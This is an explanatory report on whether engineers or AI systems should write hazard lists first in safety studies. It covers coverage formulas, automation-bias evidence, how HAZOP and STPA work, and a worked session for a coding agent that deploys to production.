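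In the main experiment, which used five models, personas raised the diversity of the AI's own hypotheses by 24% of the human level, and mixing models added another 20%. A regulator or a large company could get some of this benefit by assigning different models and starting points to different reviewers.

### Who writes the final entry

Nguyen and colleagues also varied who did which part of the work, and their results complicate the simple rule that people should go first. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final answers, hypotheses varied more across people than unaided ones did, and stories varied only slightly less. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the final answers, variety was lower in both tasks.

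Dong and Yakura's experiment seems to contradict this. Writers who saw five AI metaphors before composing their own produced a less varied pool, while those who composed a metaphor first and had AI help only with explaining it lost almost no variety.

The two studies conflict partly because they measured different text. Dong and Yakura measured the metaphor, which the AI had not touched. When they included the explanations, which the AI had helped to word, the second group's pool was also narrower than that of unaided writers. In both studies, the text that the AI worded became more alike.

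The studies still differ on the effect of reading AI ideas, and one possible reason is the form of the suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their AI to give ideas as phrases of three to five words, so people had to work out the rest, whereas Dong and Yakura showed writers complete metaphors that they could use unchanged.

As well as writing their own ideas first, the engineers should write the final entries themselves. If the AI tidies up their list, "the agent pays a supplier who has gone bust" can easily become "inadequate vendor validation". When they want prompts from the AI, short phrases are probably safer than finished hazards. The case for writing first remains. Participants gave one answer per task, so the experiment can't show how many ideas people would have listed alone but lost after reading the AI's.

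### Whether the AI should see the human list

In a blind run, the AI gets a description of the system but not the people's list. In an informed run, which human-first work needs, it gets both.

In an informed run, the AI can skip the ideas the engineers already have and build on what they know. When GPT-4o proposed new solutions to needs that students had identified, its ideas were nearly as varied as the students' own. The engineers could likewise give the AI "the agent pays a forged invoice" and ask for other ways that money could reach the wrong account. But this method explores only the harms they have already thought of, so if all four have overlooked what happens when the agent buys too little, the AI may miss it too.

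Some evidence suggests that examples narrow a model's ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues put six successful earlier ideas in GPT-4's prompt, its ideas became slightly but reliably more alike. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, the effect depended on whether every request included the same examples. When the prompt listed a few ideas to avoid, different for each request, the results were about as varied as with planned directions and contained fewer near-copies. With GPT-5.4, the strongest version of this method processed 3.7 times as much text as a plain prompt, compared with 1.6 times for planning. When every request listed the same three ideas to avoid, the results were much less varied. Pasting one human list into every session resembles this last method, although the study's examples came from the AI.

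The engineers should therefore do at least one blind run before any informed run. A blind run lets the AI divide up the problem differently from the engineers. It will produce some duplicates, but each takes only a minute or two to discard. Unlike an informed run, a blind run also keeps the two lists independent, so their overlap can later help to estimate what both have missed.

A fresh session is technically blind even after an informed one, but an engineer who has just read the informed list may describe the system in that list's terms when writing the prompt. Polyak and Balkhyoor suggest in *Before the Prompt*, without data, that ideas may already narrow when people put them into a prompt. Doing the blind run first keeps the informed list from influencing its prompt, and lets the informed run work from the human list and the blind AI list to look for what both miss.

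### A procedure for the purchasing agent

No study has tested the following steps together, or on hazards, but each has some support from the experiments above.

1. One engineer writes a factual description of the agent: what it reads, what it can do and who relies on it. The description names no hazards.
2. A model proposes five or six directions, such as supplier e-mails, payments and stock levels. The engineer adds any that are missing and gives each one a persona or a constraint.
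3. Each direction gets its own session, spread over two or three companies' models. The model writes ten short titles, replaces those that overlap, and then describes each hazard in a sentence.
4. The engineers remove duplicates. Software can group similar entries, but a person should decide, because an AI often describes different hazards in the same words. Two entries are duplicates only if they share both a cause and a harm.
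5. Once the engineers have saved their own list and merged it with the blind one, they run an informed session. They ask for hazards that the merged list lacks, and for parts of the system where it is thin.

The engineers also need a rule for when to stop. A simple one is to count the new hazards each session adds, after removing duplicates, and stop after two sessions in a row that add at most one each, provided the two used different models and different directions. If successive sessions add 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0 new hazards, for example, more sessions of the same kind would probably be a waste of time. A severe hazard found in a late session is a reason to continue, whatever the count.

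The rule can show only that this way of asking no longer produces new ideas. Ten sessions on payments will reach that point long before the engineers have a complete list, so the last sessions before stopping should differ most from the earlier ones.

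## Calculating coverage under each order

None of the timing experiments measured what share of the existing hazards people found. Siddique's paper shows how to calculate this share from assumed detection rates. A detection rate is the probability that the human or the AI, working alone, finds any particular hazard. The worked example sets the human rate, q<sub>h</sub>, at 0.85 and the AI rate, q<sub>AI</sub>, at 0.65. If the purchasing agent has 60 hazards, an engineer working alone would find 51, and the AI working alone would find 39.

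An engineer who reads the AI's list first becomes worse at finding what the AI missed. The model represents this by multiplying the human rate by four penalties, where a penalty of 1 would mean no loss.

| Penalty | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.8 | The AI's categories put a fifth of the possible hazards out of the reviewer's reach |
| Verification | 0.3 | The reviewer spends 70% of the effort checking the AI's entries, which leaves 30% for searching |
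| Self-doubt | 0.7 | The reviewer drops 30% of the hazards they notice that the AI's list lacks |
| Compressed schedule | 0.6 | Managers see how fast the AI drafts and cut the time by 40%, for example from 40 hours to 24 |

Siddique chose these illustrative values as plausible and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Their product is about 0.10, so an engineer who would find 85% of hazards working alone finds only 8.6% of the ones the AI missed.

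### Evidence for the penalties

The model builds on research into automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. Omissions are the bigger danger in a hazard list, and they are hard to catch by reviewing the list. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting, where a reviewer has to redo the work to find what is missing because nothing in the document indicates it.

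The best evidence for framing and verification comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. For some programs, the developers started from a review by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the issues in those reviews and mostly commented on the same lines of code. The AI's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, yet the developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no AI.

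That fits the idea that a list directs attention, but it doesn't show that reviewers spend 70% of their effort on verification. In *Privy* (2025), using an AI to identify privacy risks improved people's assessments, but they complained of the extra effort of working through its suggestions, and some worried that the AI was biasing their thinking.

A radiology study provides evidence for self-doubt. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays alongside supposed AI verdicts that the researchers had chosen. Four of the X-rays showed a cancer but came with a verdict of "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without the verdicts and between 20.7% and 33.0% with them, depending on how the researchers presented the verdicts. The analysis covered only five radiologists, and an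 explicit "normal" is a stronger contradiction than a hazard list that lacks an entry.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people anchor more on an AI's answer when they have less time to decide. The code review experiment suggests that using AI does not justify shorter schedules. Reviews that started from GPT-4's list took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for reviews without it, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

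*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors. This result is evidence against the idea that reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions.

### The formulas

Under AI-first, a hazard reaches the final list if the AI finds it, or if the AI misses it and the reviewer finds it. Let r be the four penalties multiplied together, so that r is the share of the reviewer's ability that survives reading the list. For one reviewer:

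$$\text{AI-first} = q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI})\, r\, q_h$$

With the values above, coverage is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the engineer working alone. Without any penalties, it would be 0.948. Framing lowers it to 0.888, verification then lowers it to 0.721, self-doubt to 0.700 and the compressed schedule to 0.680, so most of the loss comes from the assumption about verification.

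Under parallel generation, a hazard escapes only if everybody misses it. If k people and the AI make independent mistakes, the probability of that is (1 − q<sub>h</sub>)<sup>k</sup>(1 − q<sub>AI</sub>). The model then adds a shared blind spot, using a correlation ρ and a probability q<sub>s</sub> that everyone misses the same hazard:

$$\text{parallel} = 1 - \rho\, q_s - (1-\rho)(1-q_h)^k(1-q_{AI})$$

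Siddique uses three analysts, ρ = 0.3 and q<sub>s</sub> = 0.4, which gives 0.88.

Under human-first, the engineer keeps everything they found alone, and the AI may add some of what they missed. Two things limit the additions. The AI has seen the engineer's list and may stay close to it, which costs it a share v of its ability. The engineer also accepts only a share a of its correct findings:

$$\text{human-first} = q_h + (1-q_h)\, a\, (1-v)\, q_{AI}$$

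With a = 0.7 and v = 0.3, human-first coverage is 0.898. The published coverage figures are therefore 68% for AI-first, 88% for parallel and 90% for human-first.

Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be for the AI-first order to match an engineer working alone. He reports a threshold of 0.74, but the paper's formula gives about 0.836.

### Comparing like with like

The published figures show slightly lower coverage for parallel generation than for human-first, but the two calculations use different assumptions. The parallel calculation assumes three analysts instead of one. It is also the only one that lowers coverage to account for hazards missed by both the engineer and the AI, although both can overlook the same hazard under any order.

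The extra analysts add little coverage once the formula includes the blind spot. Three independent analysts who each find 85% of hazards would together find 99.7% without any AI, so the blind spot accounts for nearly all of the 12% that parallel generation misses.

With one analyst and the blind spot left in, the formula gives 0.843, which is less than the 0.85 that the engineer finds alone. This can't be right, because adding the AI's list can't remove hazards the engineer has already found. The error arises because the formula adds the blind spot to the 15% of hazards that the engineer misses, when that 15% should already include it.

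*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the correct limits on the share of hazards that two checkers both miss. That share can't exceed the better checker's miss rate, and it can't fall below the product of their miss rates unless one tends to succeed where the other fails. Barring that exception, an engineer who misses 15% of hazards and an AI that misses 35% will jointly miss between 5.25% and 15%, so parallel coverage will be between 85% and 94.75%.

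For a figure within that range, a team needs to know how strongly the misses go together. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models judged whether images offered as legal evidence were genuine. The correlation between people's and models' correctness was between 0.26 and 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they were right and wrong on the same images. If m<sub>h</sub> and m<sub>AI</sub> are the two miss rates and c is the correlation, the share that both miss is:

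$$m_h m_{AI} + c\sqrt{m_h(1-m_h)\,m_{AI}(1-m_{AI})}$$

With c = 0.3, this is about 10.4%. Judging images is a very different task from listing hazards, so the third row of the table only illustrates the effect of a moderate overlap.

| Assumptions | AI-first | Human-first | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.0% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| One analyst each, no shared blind spot | 68.0% | 89.8% | 94.75% |
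| One analyst each, misses correlated at 0.3 | 67.5% | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| One analyst each, no shared blind spot, 30% of the AI's new findings rejected under every order | 65.1% | 89.8% | 91.8% |

On equal terms, parallel generation covers the most hazards. In the second row, the engineers would end up with about 57 of the purchasing agent's 60 hazards under parallel generation, 54 under human-first and 41 under AI-first.

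The last row removes another assumption that treats the orders differently. Under every order, someone has to decide which of the AI's entries to keep, but the model assumes people reject correct entries only under human-first. If, under every order, people reject 30% of the AI's correct findings that they would not have made themselves, parallel generation's lead over human-first shrinks from five points to two.

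The remaining lead depends entirely on the assumption that the AI searches less well after seeing the engineer's list. That assumption may be wrong, because an AI that knows what the engineers have covered can concentrate on the gaps, a benefit the model leaves out. If an informed run finds more of the missing hazards than a blind run does, human-first has the highest coverage. AI-first has the lowest coverage in every row, and by a much larger margin.

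### How good the AI must be to go first

The formulas don't support Siddique's conclusion that whether a tool helps or harms depends entirely on how people use it and not on how capable it is. In the next table, the AI's detection rate rises while everything else stays fixed, with one analyst and no shared blind spot.

| AI's detection rate | AI-first | Human-first | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 68.0% | 89.8% | 94.75% |
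| 0.80 | 81.7% | 90.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.90 | 90.9% | 91.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.95 | 95.4% | 92.0% | 99.25% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 92.4% | 100% |

AI-first overtakes human-first when the AI's rate reaches about 0.91. Human-first gains little from a better AI because seeing the engineer's list reduces the AI's ability by 30%, and the engineer then rejects 30% of its correct findings. Only 49% of what the AI could add gets onto the list, so even a perfect AI would leave human-first at 92.4% coverage. Under AI-first, the reviewer is assumed to keep every correct entry, so a perfect AI would give 100% coverage.

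Real reviewers do reject correct AI findings that they see first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI had already marked and dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly found. They detected 85.2% of cancers, only slightly more than the 83.6% that the AI detected alone. If AI-first reviewers also reject 30% of the correct entries that they wouldn't have found themselves, AI-first overtakes human-first only when the AI's rate reaches 0.96.

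The acceptance rate of 0.7 is also uncertain. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 17% of a computer's correct findings, which suggests a rate of 0.83. But the readers had probably already made some of those findings themselves, and these are easy to accept.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. It reanalysed ten datasets of yes-or-no judgments on matters such as skin cancer and deepfake videos, and found that when an AI correctly contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. At that rate, human-first coverage falls from 89.8% to 87.3%, and AI-first overtakes it when the AI's rate is about 0.87. The 34% is probably too low for hazards, because an engineer who never thought of duplicate orders has less reason to resist the AI's suggestion than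 a person who has already judged a mole harmless and has a view to defend.

Berger and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second person judged the disputed cases without seeing the AI's advice. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. People who received the AI's advice directly agreed with it in 20% of the disputes where it was wrong, so the remedy lets more false entries through. The engineers could copy it by having someone who didn't write the human list judge the AI's additions.

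One experiment shows why reading an AI's output first works better when the AI is more accurate. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), 20 volunteers with no background in radiology looked for cancers in mammograms, with a red box marking the area that a computer supposedly found suspicious. They missed 29% of the cancers when the box was there from the start and 21% when they searched first and saw the box afterwards. But when the box marked the cancer correctly, they missed 6% with the box there from the start and 11% when they searched first. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided there was no cancer were more willing to ignore the box.

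The advantage of searching first came from images where the box marked the wrong place. When an image showed a cancer but had no box, the order made no reliable difference. A hazard list always draws attention to something, so the images with a misplaced box are probably the closer comparison.

### How much ability reviewers keep

The crossing point also depends on r, the share of a reviewer's ability that remains after reading the AI's list. Studies in other fields allow rough estimates of r. In the code review experiment, the AI's list missed 58% of the planted problems, and developers who started from it added about 8 percentage points, or 14% of the missing problems. Developers without the AI found 50% of the planted problems, so r is about 14/50, or 28%, although this calculation mixes an average with medians.

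Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues, which looked at cancers that a computer had failed to mark. Readers who saw the computer's output found 21% of those cancers, and readers who didn't found 46%. In Bernstein's own study, the share that radiologists found fell from 97.3% to between 67.0% and 79.3%.

| Source of the estimate | Ability kept (r) | AI-first coverage | AI rate at which AI-first overtakes human-first |
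|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique's illustrative penalties | 0.10 | 68% | 0.91 |
| Tufano and colleagues | 0.28 | 73% | 0.89 |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 0.46 | 79% | 0.86 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, largest loss | 0.69 | 85% | 0.78 |
| Bernstein and colleagues, smallest loss | 0.82 | 89% | 0.67 |

All the measured losses are smaller than the one Siddique assumes, partly because nobody in these studies had their schedule cut. When the AI finds 65% of hazards, human-first gives higher coverage in every row. In the last row, AI-first coverage is at least as high once the AI finds 67%.

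The losses in hazard work are probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom, because an engineer has to think of hazards that aren't in front of them, while a radiologist can see the whole X-ray whatever the AI reports. Even so, 0.91 is not a safe threshold for switching. A better AI could also change r, because people who trust it more may search less.

### What the model leaves out

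The model doesn't account for false alarms, so an AI could raise both its detection rate and the calculated coverage by listing every conceivable failure. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI systems detected more suspected cancers than the human first readers did. They also produced between 0.065 and 0.147 false alarms per X-ray, compared with 0.002 for the human readers.

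The model also omits the time needed to review false alarms. Suppose 60% of the AI's entries for the purchasing agent are real hazards. The AI then has to list 65 entries to supply 39 real hazards. At a minute and a half per entry, the engineers need over an hour and a half to check them. Under parallel generation, about 33 of the 39 will repeat hazards the engineer has already found, so most of that time yields nothing new. An AI that has seen the engineer's list can leave out the repeats, and the time saved may matter more to a busy team than a few points of coverage.

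In other tasks, the two lists overlap far less. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 recommended about 2.4 times as many code changes as human reviewers but caught only 10% of the issues the reviewers raised. A newer model would probably do better, but overlap this low is a reason to use both lists, though it also makes checking them a lot of work.

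The orders also don't get equal time, because only the AI-first figure assumes that managers have cut the schedule to 60%. Siddique writes that schedule cuts also affect the other two orders, parallel generation less severely, but the formulas for those orders leave this out. Without the cut, AI-first coverage rises only to 70%, so the cut doesn't explain why AI-first does badly.

If everyone's time is cut to 60%, however, human-first falls to 66.6%, just below AI-first at 68.0%, while parallel generation reaches 82.9%. Similarly, on the ten-minute essays in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who got the chatbot late did worst. Human-first's place below AI-first depends on the model's assumption that someone with 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards, but people usually find the easy ones early. If an engineer instead finds a share of 1 − 0.15<sup>t</sup> in a fraction t of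 the full time, which still gives 85% for a full session, the results are 78% for human-first, 69% for AI-first and 89% for parallel generation.

Finally, a single detection rate treats all hazards as equally easy to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that independent software teams made some of the same mistakes. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are difficult for AI too. Adding more models may not help much, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that using different model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the blind spot.

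If 6 of the purchasing agent's 60 hazards would never occur to the engineers or the AI, no order can cover more than 90%. The engineers' list and the AI's list may still agree closely. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who treat an AI's information as independent of their own count the shared part twice. An engineer who takes agreement between the lists as proof that both are complete makes a similar mistake.

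### What a team should measure

A team doesn't need to measure the four penalties separately, because only their product affects the result. It can estimate everything the formulas need from an earlier system whose hazards are now well known, preferably from unpublished incident records that the AI can't have seen in training:

- **The two detection rates.** One group of engineers and the AI each list the system's hazards separately, and the team counts how many of the known ones each finds.
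- **The ability reviewers keep.** A second group gets an AI list from which the team has removed some known hazards. The share that this group restores, divided by the share of the same hazards that the first group found, is r. The second group should work to the schedule it would really have.
- **What the AI adds.** Among the hazards that the engineers missed, the team counts how many the AI finds in a blind run and in an informed run. These counts replace the guesses about the shared blind spot and about how far the human list constrains the AI.
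- **Acceptance.** The team records how many of the AI's correct additions the engineers keep, and how many of its false ones.
- **Time.** The team records the minutes spent writing, checking and merging under each order.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a similar audit for doctors and AI, in which both judge the same cases and auditors compare the two sets of errors. It warns that the audit needs a reliable reference answer for every case, and that the hospital must repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model. A hazard identification audit would also need repeating, since a new model could have a different detection rate and miss different hazards.

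Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer would restore 30% of removed hazards in the long run, the share restored in a single test that removes 20 hazards from the AI's list could easily fall anywhere from 10% to 50%. A team should combine results from several past systems before using them to choose an order.

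## Running a hazard study with an AI system

Safety engineers usually identify hazards by dividing the system into parts and asking the same questions about each one, following a widely used method such as HAZOP or STPA. These methods affect the choice of order in which people and the AI system should generate ideas, because they supply many of the cues that people in a brainstorm get from one another.

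### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the usual method in chemical plants and refineries. Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*, describe how it works:

1. A team of specialists divides the plant's diagram into sections called nodes, such as the pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor.
2. For each node, the team combines parameters, such as flow, pressure and temperature, with guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less". Each combination that makes sense is a deviation, such as "no flow".
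3. The team lists realistic causes of the deviation, such as a closed valve or a failed pump.
4. It works out the consequences of each cause, such as an overheated reactor.
5. It records the existing safeguards, such as a temperature alarm, and recommends more if these aren't enough.

The answers go into a worksheet. The engineers could treat the purchasing agent's stream of orders as a node, as they would a pipe. "No orders" would lead them to consider empty shelves, and "more orders" would lead them to consider a warehouse full of printer paper.

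### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is newer and more common in aviation, defence and the car industry. As Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), traditional methods look mainly for parts that fail and conditions that deviate from the plan, while software often causes accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA to catch such cases as well. It has four steps, shown here for the purchasing agent:

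1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, such as paying money for nothing, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" in a narrow sense, for a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst case. One example is a company that owes money for goods it doesn't need.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The finance manager sets the agent's spending limit, the agent places orders and pays invoices, and delivery records tell the agent what has arrived.
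3. They take each command in the diagram, called a control action, and ask how it could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command, give one that does harm, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Paying a forged invoice is an unsafe control action of the second type.
4. They look for loss scenarios, which explain how this could come about. The agent might pay the forged invoice because it checks only the supplier's name.

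Most of what an engineer would put on an ordinary hazard list therefore appears in STPA as an unsafe control action or a loss scenario. Using an AI is attractive mainly because there can be so many of these. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

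### What carries over from brainstorming

Most experiments on idea generation gave people an open question, so their results only partly apply to a HAZOP or an STPA. The worksheet used in these methods keeps giving people new cues, so seeing an AI's list early helps them less. It may also do less harm, because a list mostly about payments can't make them skip the worksheet's row on deliveries.

But someone using the methods still has to decide what the nodes or controllers are, think of causes, and imagine the circumstances in which a normal action becomes dangerous. This is ordinary idea generation, so the case for people writing first still applies. A HAZOP is also a meeting in which people take turns to speak, so a team can lose causes to production blocking even if it works through every guide word.

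The structure also makes some omissions visible, because a hazard missing from a worksheet may leave an empty box. But if a whole row is missing, there is no empty box to notice. For example, if nobody includes the supplier's own ordering software in the control structure, the team will never apply a guide word to it. The order in which people and the AI system contribute ideas therefore matters most in the first draft of the nodes or the control structure.

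### How good AI hazard lists are

The first tests are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. The questions already contained the possible hazards, so the experiment tested whether ChatGPT could judge hazards, not whether it could find them. Diemert and Weber also noticed that reading ChatGPT's reasoning often gave them insights that weren't in the answer.

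Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for an STPA of an emergency braking system and a system that manages electricity demand. When they asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe control actions in published human analyses. When they took it through the method step by step, it found all of them and some new ones. The results were most thorough when experts studied each answer before asking the next question, but those results also drew on the experts' own knowledge.

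A prompt written in STPA's terminology raised the share of correct entries by six percentage points compared with general instructions, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action. A team that wants coverage should probably use general instructions and accept the extra wrong entries.

Later results range from 19% of entries being valid to 98% being correct and useful, partly because the researchers gave the models different amounts of help. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini a plant diagram and had them write whole worksheets unaided. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so similarity is evidently a poor test of a hazard list. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34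 per worksheet, but even if 37% were valid, that would be only about 13.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also used GPT-4o in a hazard study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, but people had already defined the losses, hazards and control structure. Reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second figure is too high. The prompt also listed hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios were about those systems, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. That leaves 27 of the 50 that were useful for the brakes. The example also comes from a public handbook that may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

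In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) reports that ChatGPT's risk analyses of four kinds of machine agreed completely with the reference analyses, but only after rounds of expert feedback. This result doesn't show how much ChatGPT would have found without the experts.

Models also differ in how many unsafe control actions they list. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), software created a box for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model had to fill each box or explain why it didn't apply. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Nobody checked how many were valid. Each model also drew its own control structure, so the longer lists may partly reflect more detailed structures.

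Written rules for the analysis are easy to add to a prompt, and Tetteh and colleagues found that they help. Their rules included covering all four types of unsafe action and never inventing a safety standard. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, the rules raised the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

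### Missing context and unreliable risk ratings

The most recent evaluation, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from real hazard analyses in the car industry. In every case, a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models received details of the situation, such as the road, weather and speeds, and had to describe the accident, name the people at risk and rate the risk.

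With a few worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But the best score for explaining how the situation leads to the accident was only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details that make a situation dangerous. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. (As printed, the situation in that example doesn't mention a hill, so some of the gap may come from information the model never received.)

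The risk ratings were worse. The industry's standard sorts hazards into classes by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. At best, the right class was chosen 53% of the time. The best model reached 0.26 out of 1 on a score that gives rare classes equal weight. A few simple rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating how easily people could avoid the harm.

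Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous error more common. They rated 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing only ordinary quality control, up from 15% without written reasoning. Siddique cites a similar finding from a 2025 study by Collier and colleagues, in which language models were adequate at thinking of hazards but struggled with numerical risk assessment.

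None of these evaluations measured coverage of hazards that later caused real incidents, and none compared human-first with AI-first work. Stronger models have come out since, so the error rates may now be lower. The evidence supports using an AI to propose hazards, but not to decide which ones matter.

### What expert teams miss

Human lists have gaps too. Leveson describes Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant where an experienced HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened. The team missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down automatically, and this contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which knew nothing about the fire, identified the cause with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

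The case shows that a long, expert and independently reviewed list can miss a serious hazard. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that STPA is generally better, because the researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something and the account comes from STPA's developer. But the kinds of gaps they found matter for AI agents. The HAZOP team had paid too little attention to missing logic in automated controllers, conflicts between controllers, and operators' wrong assumptions about the automation.

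Even reference lists by leading experts can be incomplete. Raeisdanaei and colleagues found that the STPA handbook didn't link unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or non-patient". GPT-4o suggested the link, and the scoring counted the suggestion as an error.

There is little evidence on how much expert teams disagree. In the car study by Wu and colleagues, two engineers who independently reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the entries. They had trained together on the same definitions and were reviewing existing analyses, so two teams producing their own analyses would probably agree much less. Siddique says that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine, but gives no data.

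### Who goes first at each stage

A team doesn't have to choose one order for a whole study. Siddique recommends choosing it separately for each activity, and describes a fourth arrangement in which people do all the safety reasoning and the AI does only clerical work. The evidence above suggests the following division:

| Stage | Who goes first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and system boundary | People, then the AI looks for gaps | They depend on what the organisation values and is responsible for |
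| Nodes or control structure | People, then the AI looks for gaps | Every later question depends on them |
| Empty worksheet | Software or the AI | It contains questions but no answers |
| Unsafe actions, causes and scenarios | People and the AI in parallel | People keep their own ideas, and the AI covers the tedious combinations |
| Risk ratings | People, privately | The tested models rate risk badly |
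| Formatting and cross-references | The AI | A person can check the result quickly |

Asking the AI to look for gaps in the losses works only if the prompt does not say the list is complete. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events beyond those they had listed. In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing.

A team can safely use guide words to enumerate possible hazards early in two ways. Software can produce a blank worksheet that pairs every control action with every guide word before anyone has written a hazard, because an empty box doesn't suggest an answer. The AI can also fill in its own copy at any time after people have fixed the control structure, provided that nobody who is still writing can see it. If people see the filled copy before they finish writing, the exercise becomes AI-first, however systematic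 the guide words are.

Separating clerical work from reasoning takes care, because tasks that look clerical, such as removing duplicates, can require reasoning. An AI that merges "deploys the wrong version" with "deploys the right version to the wrong customers" has deleted a hazard.

### A worked session

Suppose a company runs an online booking service for medical clinics. Its AI coding agent already takes requests from a task list, writes code and runs tests. The company now wants to let the agent deploy changes to the live service without a person approving each one.

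Six people take part. Four analysts write down hazards: the developer who set up the agent, an engineer who handles night-time breakdowns, a security engineer and the head of customer support. A facilitator runs the session, and an operator works with the AI in another room. Neither writes down hazards, because the operator sees the AI's list early and the facilitator has to treat all the lists alike.

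The day before the study, the developer writes a one-page factual description of the agent. It names no hazards and puts each assumption on its own line, such as "the test system has no real patient data". Someone else then checks each assumption.

| Time | Analysts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Write losses alone for ten minutes, then agree on them and on the system boundary | Off |
| 9:30 | Draw the control structure | Off |
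| 10:15 | Accept or reject suggestions, then fix the structure | Suggests missing losses, controllers and feedback |
| 10:30 | Break | Software prepares the empty worksheet |
| 10:45 | Write hazards alone for an hour | Writes its own lists in the other room |
| 11:45 | Lunch, while the facilitator and operator remove duplicates within each list | Off |
| 12:45 | Read and check one another's hazards and the AI's | Off |
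| 14:05 | Break | Off |
| 14:15 | Write alone again | Looks for what the merged list lacks |
| 14:45 | Settle disputed entries, then rate severity privately | Off |
| 15:30 | End | Off |

**Losses and control structure.** The analysts agree on three losses: patients miss care, medical data leaks, and clinics can't use the service. Their diagram has six control actions. The agent can merge a change, deploy a release, roll one back and change settings. The automatic test system can block a release, and the night engineer can pause the agent. The AI points out that the diagram has no feedback from the clinics, so the agent wouldn't detect failing bookings if its own monitoring looked normal. The analysts add a feedback line for support calls.

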